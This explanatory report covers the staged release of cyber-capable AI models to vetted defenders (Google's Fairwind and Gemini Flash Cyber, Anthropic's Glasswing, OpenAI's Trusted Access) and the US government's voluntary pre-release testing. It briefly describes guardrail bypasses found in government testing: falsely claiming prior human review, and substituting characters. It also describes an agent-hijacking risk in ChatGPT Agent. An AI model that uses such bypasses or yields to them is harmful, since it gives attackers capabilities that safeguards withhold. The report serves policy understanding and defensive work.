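# Google's Fairwind Program and the restricted release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders

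## Why AI models that find software flaws are released in stages

Google announced the AI model Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. The company's launch post, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described it as Google's strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A select group of cybersecurity defenders received the model first (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026). On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

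A defender is any person or organization that protects computer systems, such as a hospital's security team, a national cyber agency, or a company that makes software. In a restricted release, a provider gives a model only to chosen users, under conditions, while a general release makes the model available to any paying developer, business or consumer the provider serves. Two rival AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had each put defenders ahead of other customers before Google did, both in April 2026, though in rather different ways.

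### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a small company makes a booking program that two thousand dental clinics use, and a mistake in the code would let an outsider read patients' records. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner does not allow. It may go unnoticed and do no harm for years. To read the records, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the vulnerability.

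Suppose a security researcher notices the mistake and reports it privately to the company. The programmers confirm the report, write a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and check that booking still works. This takes twenty days, but the patch doesn't protect a clinic until the clinic installs it. Some machines update themselves the same night. Others wait until someone has a free afternoon, and the last clinic installs the patch on day sixty. That clinic was vulnerable for all sixty days, and for the last forty the patch was public, which gave attackers a hint about where to look.

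An AI model that reads code well can shorten the search for the mistake from years to hours, and it may help write the patch, but it does not affect when a receptionist restarts the computer. Such a model is also dual-use, meaning useful for both defense and attack. The company and a thief could give it the same code and the same request, and the answer would help either of them. AI companies therefore build guardrails, measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them and filtering its inputs and outputs.

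Guardrails also get in the way of honest users. A programmer at the booking company may want to run a working exploit on a test machine to prove that the vulnerability is real, and later that the patch closes it, but a filter that blocks exploits blocks her too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally released models carry guardrails that "block most cyber work", and that it is still trying to stop these guardrails from catching harmless coding requests.

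### The argument for a head start

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws, but defenders have more to do. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) observes that defenders have to secure a system against every threat, while attackers need only one vulnerability. Defenders must also find the vulnerability, fix it and get the fix onto users' machines before an attacker finds and uses it. If both receive an equally good model at the same time, the attacker will often finish first.

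The booking program shows how much a head start could help. The example assumes that the company finds the vulnerability on the day it gets the model, and that an attacker with the same model needs ten days to find it and build an exploit. If both get the model at the same time, the slowest clinic is in danger for fifty days, from day ten to day sixty. If the company gets it ten days earlier, the danger lasts forty days. A lead of fifty days would remove it altogether. A shorter lead does not protect every clinic, but it still helps those that install the patch quickly. The size of the benefit depends just as much on how long patching and installing take, and early access to a model does little to speed up installation.

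The argument became urgent in 2026 because vulnerabilities had become easier to find. Many had gone unfixed because only a few skilled experts could find and exploit them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview then found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic said the model had made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering, and it expected this ability to spread before long, perhaps to developers less interested in deploying it safely.

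The case for staged release depends heavily on that last expectation. It makes most sense while one company is some weeks or months ahead. If no one else could ever match the model, its developer could simply withhold it, and if attackers already had its equal, defenders would be catching up. Staged release also assumes that the chosen defenders maintain the software that matters and can patch flaws about as fast as they find them. Google accepted this reasoning for its Fairwind Program, which it launched on 2 September 2026 to give vetted defenders early or exclusive use of its models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers partners such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services "a critical head start against cyber threats".

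### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organizations for defensive work and had no plan to release the model generally. The eleven launch partners were the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services. Google therefore received a model through a restricted release six months before it ran its own for Carbon. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organizations, which were responsible for critical software infrastructure, also had access. The figure of 40 sometimes given for the whole project leaves out the launch partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial group at roughly 50.

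Members could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and on which much commercial software depends. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. It eventually wanted to let its users deploy models of this class at scale, but first it needed guardrails that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less risky Claude Opus model.

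Limiting a release to a closed group excludes other defenders. Software makers that were not among the fifty had no access to the model, and the project's original terms limited what members could share about their findings. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the terms that month to let members share key information outside the program, and in June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations.

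Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That number counts discoveries, and a discovery doesn't make the clinics in the example safer until they install a patch. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

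### Trusted Access for Cyber

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a different arrangement. The company's general model at the time, GPT-5.4, was already widely available with guardrails, even though OpenAI had classed its hacking ability as "high" under the Preparedness Framework, its scale for grading dangerous capabilities. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a program started in February, users who passed an identity check met fewer refusals when they used existing models for security work. Those willing to authenticate themselves further as cybersecurity defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer requests and to have additional capabilities.

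One addition was the analysis of compiled software, the form in which most programs reach users, without access to the source code. Security teams do this to look for malware and vulnerabilities in products they did not write. Because GPT-5.4-Cyber was more permissive, OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model, for instance under agreements not to retain their data. The wider program was to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

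Guardrails still apply after a defender is approved. OpenAI said of a later model, GPT-5.5, that approved defenders get fewer automatic refusals during authorized work, but that the company still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could evaluate its abilities and guardrails rather than use it for defense.

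### How the designs differ and where they stand

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic had restricted an entire model, Mythos Preview, so customers who wanted it for ordinary programming could not get it. OpenAI kept selling its general model and restricted only the permissive version.

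OpenAI presented its choice as a matter of principle. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks. This objection to a list of fifty organizations has some merit, but the difference between the two companies' choices may have come partly from their models. OpenAI believed that its guardrails were good enough for its current models, while Anthropic believed that it did not yet have guardrails good enough for Mythos Preview. When a capable model is on general release, an attacker who gets around the guardrails can use its abilities immediately. Withholding the model lowers that risk but leaves most defenders without it. Within a fortnight, Carbon went from a model that only chosen defenders could use to a general product.

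Since April the two programs have grown more alike. Anthropic began to loosen its hold over the summer, when, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers on its Enterprise plans could run scans of their own code with a Mythos model. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program. An earlier version of that program had eased the guardrails on the company's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The new one has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gives the terms:

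| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses, including exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

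Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government. An independent researcher needs only a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a phone camera to apply for Defense Access. Anthropic generally retains members' data to watch for misuse, and it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. This tiered system is much closer to OpenAI's April scheme than to the original Glasswing.

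OpenAI has become more cautious with its strongest cyber model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November 2026, introduced a model for finding vulnerabilities and developing fixes. Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a blog summary of the announcement, identifies them as members of a program named Daybreak Red, whose other customers will get the model later. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the model's cyber rating from High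 to Critical. Trusted Access seems to continue under the Daybreak name, since the "Join Daybreak" button on the announcement leads to the Trusted Access application form.

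## May to August 2026: the US government's voluntary tests before release

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided which defenders would get their strongest cyber abilities first. From May 2026 the US government also arranged to examine more of these models before release. That month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind and two other companies. By August the White House had completed a voluntary framework that lets AI companies submit models for hacking tests before release. Google later said it had taken part with Carbon, and some accounts then confused the framework with Google's own Fairwind Program.

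### CAISI and the agreements of 5 May

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the old institute in August 2024. The companies later renegotiated these agreements to match CAISI's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

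Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI also signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover evaluations before a model becomes public, further assessments afterwards, and joint research, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

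CAISI says developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or removed guardrails. An ordinary version might refuse to write an exploit, which would prevent evaluators from measuring how well it can hack. A version without guardrails shows them what an attacker could do after bypassing the guardrails or stealing the model. CAISI's announcement does not commit Google or any other developer to provide such a version every time.

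The companies were vague about what they would provide. Rozen and Godoy's Reuters article *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reported that a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised access to "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft mentioned building shared datasets and testing methods but did not name any models.

In earlier tests, Anthropic and CAISI found that users could get around Anthropic's guardrails by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had patched these faults. OpenAI and CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. They found that a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach during a session, and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

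CAISI had not made clear what standards it would use to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is harder than finding a fault in a product. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". A threat model describes who might attack, by what means and with what resources. Evaluators who consider only a lone amateur may pass a model that would greatly help a skilled criminal group.

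### From a shelved draft to Executive Order 14409

President Trump's administration had favored fast innovation with few restraints until the May agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change. The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. Officials also considered compulsory measures. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Another would have required government reviews of all new models.

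Trump chose a voluntary scheme and was due to sign an order on 21 May, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the order he signed on 2 June a scaled-back version of that draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the two as nearly identical. However, an earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a model, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and the signed order gives it up to 30.

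The result was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include the most capable AI models "where appropriate". It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritize the distribution of patches.

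Early access to a model does little to shorten the slow steps that follow a discovery. The clearinghouse might help with those steps, but the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### What a developer can do under the framework

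Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, and the threshold is classified.

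The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to select those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although several news reports count them back from public release. The difference is large for a staged release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to hospital security teams on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, it could have the model only from 2 October, a day after the hospitals.

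Under the order, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, although The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that the government can designate them. The order gives no criteria for the choice, and it does not stop a company from running its own early-access program with defenders it chooses. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

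Because developers would be trusting the government with valuable secrets when they submit unreleased models, the order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone authorized to handle a model will leak or steal it). The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The framework is also supposed to limit how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but the order lets the agencies set those limits. The agencies have an interest in what the limits are, since three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

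On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House held a staff-level meeting with companies to go over the framework. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists Google.

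The White House has kept the framework private, so its known terms are mostly those the order told the agencies to write. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official replied to this point that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the official also did not immediately explain how the government would report test results or what metrics it would use. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

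### Whether a bad result can delay a release

Under the order, a bad result cannot delay a release unless the developer chooses to wait. Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer may decline to submit a model, and may release one that alarms the evaluators. The 30-day period need not delay a release much either, because it is a maximum and the developer can use it to finish its own tests.

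The government has stronger powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with more guardrails. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, and DW reported that it covered some Anthropic employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

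Anthropic worked with the government on security, and Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as saying "A license is no longer required" to export the models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI worked closely with officials before the model's debut on 9 July.

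The suspension affected defenders too. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to free Anthropic's model, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerabilities in networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

A second article in The Next Web argues that the classified thresholds and the 30-day preview amount to a "de facto gating mechanism", which companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. This seems too strong for the framework alone, because a company can stay out of it. The argument is stronger after the events of June, because a developer that had watched Commerce cut off Fable 5 in its first week would have good reason to show officials its next model in advance, even though nothing in the order links a test result to export controls.

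### The argument over a voluntary scheme

The administration's first argument is speed, since an executive order can take effect without waiting for Congress. In his order, Trump also attributes the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in an analysis by a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, but acknowledged that some people might disagree with the 30-day length. Supporters also argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late.

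Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May, said the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". Voluntary testing had given CAISI access to closely guarded material, including unreleased models, versions without guardrails and, from Anthropic, detailed documentation of known vulnerabilities. A company that feared losing permission to sell a model might hand over only what the law required. The more than 40 completed evaluations are good evidence that developers will cooperate without a legal duty, at least while they expect to benefit.

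Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmark itself. Its contents could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well on known questions. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the procedures for submitting a model or the criteria for choosing partners.

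The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Britain, whose AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, soon had an example of the first. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either developer. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

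Some models are outside the framework because their developers have little reason to take part. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. CAISI and the UK institute evaluated it that month and found that its guardrails did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, described this finding in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). He cited estimates that Chinese models were only three to six months behind the leading American ones. If that is right, tests of American models can give defenders a few months' warning of the abilities attackers will soon have, but cannot keep those abilities from attackers for long.

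Despite its experience in June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a process would give the government more power than the voluntary framework does, but it would also give developers published rules and a known procedure, which Anthropic lacked when Commerce restricted its models.

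In October, Mingyan Liu made a more modest proposal in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers whose models they would judge. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The plan would take extra time and resources, but it would answer much of the objection to secrecy without making the benchmark public.

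### CAISI loses its director and its independence

The order did not give CAISI the leading role. It does not name the center, and it mentions NIST's director only as someone the lead agencies should consult. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of that report, some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

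Despite the pause, CAISI and the UK institute published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's AI plan required CAISI to study them.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. The AI researcher Collin Burns lasted four days in April before the administration removed him. Fall took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced out both men. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than a month, also became CAISI's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

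In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

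The center still had no permanent leader on 8 November, two days before Google put Carbon on general release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the center "tiny" and said that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. Reporting to the White House may have brought the testers closer to officials who can act on a bad result. But defenders can learn what the government found in a new model only from what the developer chooses to publish.

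## July to September 2026: Google's restricted cyber models and the launch of Fairwind

Google began restricting its own models while the White House was still writing the voluntary framework. On 21 July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and reserved it for governments and trusted partners. On 2 September, it announced a stronger successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and the Fairwind Program, through which defenders could apply to use the new model. Both are cyber models, which are versions of Gemini that Google offers to vetted defenders for security work.

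Google chooses Fairwind's partners itself. Its announcements and the June executive order both use the phrase "trusted partners", which may explain some of the later confusion between the two schemes.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google made 3.5 Flash Cyber by further training 3.5 Flash, from its line of fast, cheap models, on security work. Popa and Flynn (2026) explained in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* why they had started from a small model. A program can run in a vast number of ways, and a vulnerability may appear in only a few of them. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a billion paths. One call to a large, expensive model covers few of these, but a team can afford to run a cheap model over the same code many times.

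If a cheap model has a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular vulnerability in one pass, five independent passes have an 83 percent chance of spotting it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Real passes are not independent, because a model tends to miss the same things each time. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic cyber models can get stuck reporting the same issue over and over.

They therefore counted how many different issues each model found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Given a fixed number of calls, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The other two models missed ten of the 55. The extra training was useful, but the ordinary model, which any developer could buy, found only eight fewer.

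Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's latest model at the time. In a related test on new changes to Chrome's code, Google left out more recent rivals because their guardrails made them refuse the task. One strength of that test was that its vulnerabilities were unpublished, so no model could have learned them in training.

A Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in the company's cloud services also tried the model. Within two hours, the model had found ways for an outsider to run commands on Google's systems through public interfaces, as well as a memory fault in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections, one that randomizes where a program keeps things in memory and another that stops an attacker from writing new code into memory and running it. This result explains the restricted release better than any benchmark score does, because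 the same work would be valuable to criminals.

Google limited access to the model at first. Popa and Flynn said that governments and trusted partners would get it "soon", as a pilot and only through CodeMender, Google's software agent for finding, verifying and patching vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had published no price, selection criteria or date for general release. Google also had not said how often the model raised false alarms or how often programmers accepted its patches.

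### How CodeMender works

Google had introduced CodeMender about nine months earlier, in October 2025. At launch, the agent had already contributed 72 security fixes over six months to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to *Google Cloud Security launches CodeMender for bug fixes* (Mitchell, 2025). CodeMender consists of a language model and a harness, the instructions, tools and control logic that turn the model's answers into a sequence of actions. The part that does the reasoning runs on Google's servers. A smaller program, the client, runs on the customer's machine, where it reads files and carries out commands.

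The dental clinics' booking program, with the mistake that exposes patients' records, can show the cycle.

To find vulnerabilities, a programmer points CodeMender at the code. The client sends the agent the files or fragments it requests, and the model traces how data moves through them. For example, it might detect that the program takes a record number from a web address and fetches that record without checking who requested it. The programmer can instead import a list of suspected vulnerabilities from another scanner. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists support for the major programming languages, including C, C++, Java, Python and JavaScript.

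To verify the vulnerability, CodeMender builds the booking program in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment that the customer controls. It then writes an exploit and runs it there. If the exploit, logged in as one invented patient, retrieves another's record, the vulnerability is real.

Google Cloud says in its marketing that this step will "eliminate false positives", but in its documentation it claims only to reduce them, which is more accurate. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one proves little, because a more patient attacker might succeed. A team that looks only at confirmed findings will save a lot of time but will occasionally dismiss a dangerous vulnerability.

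The agent then writes a patch, a change to the code that is supposed to remove the cause of the problem and not merely block the one exploit. In the booking program, the patch should check the patient's identity wherever the program fetches a record, rather than just reject the web address that the exploit used. The programmer sees the patch as a list of lines to remove and add.

CodeMender tests the patched program, and a language model judges whether the software still does what its owner intended. These checks can miss broken features, because tests cover only the situations that someone, or some model, thought to include, and the judge may well share the blind spots of the model that wrote the patch. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* therefore overstates their reliability when it says they ensure that the patch does not break existing features. Because of these limits,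 a developer must review and approve each patch before CodeMender can add it to the customer's code.

Google says CodeMender's whole cycle produces patches ready for use in minutes, compared with weeks for manual work. That doesn't include the time developers take to review a patch or customers take to install it. TechRepublic cited an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that the average time to exploit was negative seven days, meaning that attackers were on average using a vulnerability a week before its patch came out. CodeMender could improve on that only by finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, and TechRepublic noted that Google had not shown such an effect in other companies' working systems.

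Google restricted the cyber model inside CodeMender to governments and trusted partners, but it offered the tool more widely with its public models. On the day it announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, Google opened a preview of CodeMender that ran on those public models. In the preview, selected business customers could evaluate the tool but not use it in production, according to TechRepublic. By September, any Google Cloud customer could secure code with CodeMender and a public model.

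### The launch of 2 September

Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, announced Fairwind. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that defenders had to choose between enormous models that were expensive to run across a large body of code and small open-weight models that required them to build all the surrounding tools themselves. Fairwind offered them a third choice, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber inside CodeMender.

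Flynn promised trusted defenders "a vital adaptation window" before attackers could exploit the new capabilities. He did not say how long the window would last, and the announcement gave no end date.

Google made the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available the same day. The two models share a foundation, and training in cybersecurity had improved both. The public model has guardrails that restrict offensive hacking. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the cyber version has "a more permissive set of mitigations", so Google limited it to trusted defenders. Markovic (2026) gives the same explanation in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*. The arrangement closely resembled OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

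Low cost was a large part of the appeal. The public 3.8 Flash cost developers $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, introductory prices due to double in January 2027. Glasswing's prices for Claude Mythos Preview were about 33 times as high. However, Google did not publish a price for the cyber version, and warned that 3.8 Flash sometimes uses more tokens because it takes extra reasoning steps. A defender comparing costs would need to know the price of a completed scan.

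### How good the model was, and who measured it

Google and its subsidiaries supplied most of the evidence for 3.8 Flash Cyber. The main results were these:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Comparison | Who ran or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | 86.2% | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%; Claude Mythos 5 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%; Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber 77.5% | Google |
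| Google's internal test: finding vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages | 71% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 58.9%; Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber 46.6% | Google |
| CWE-Bench: patching vulnerabilities at the first attempt | 47.2% | A leading frontier model, 47.8% | Collinear, an outside company |
| Correct patches for vulnerabilities in Chrome | 2.6 times more | The best commercial models | Google's Chrome Security team |
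| Internal penetration-testing benchmark | Recall 7.5–9.7% higher | Other leading frontier models | Wiz, which Google owns |

CyberGym uses hundreds of vulnerabilities from real software. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber led its nearest rival, OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, by 0.6 points, or six tasks in a thousand, according to a transcription of Google's chart in Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The lead looks like more than two points in SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026), which compared Google's score with those of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but left out GPT-5.5-Cyber. Agentpedia also warns that Google chose the settings for its competitors' models. These results suggest that 3.8 Flash Cyber was about as good as the best models at this task, but not that it was clearly ahead.

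Google said it built the 20-language test because most of CyberGym is of no direct use to a hospital whose software is in Java or Python. Android Authority reported that 3.5 Flash Cyber scored 12 points lower on this test than the ordinary Gemini 3.7 Flash, a public model that Google released about three weeks after announcing the cyber model. Governments in the July pilot may therefore have had a lead of only a few weeks, and spent late August with a weaker vulnerability finder than any developer could buy. The test is Google's own and measures only finding, so the cyber model may still have been better at patching or at tasks that the public model's guardrails blocked.

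The CWE-Bench result is the only one in the table from outside Google. On this test of patching, Collinear found 3.8 Flash Cyber practically level with a leading model that Google did not name, and Google stressed that its model was much cheaper. 3.8 Flash Cyber failed to produce a correct patch at the first attempt in more than half of the tasks, so "deployment-ready patches in minutes" does not describe every patch it writes. CodeMender's tests and the developer's review are meant to catch incorrect patches, but each one they catch takes up a developer's time.

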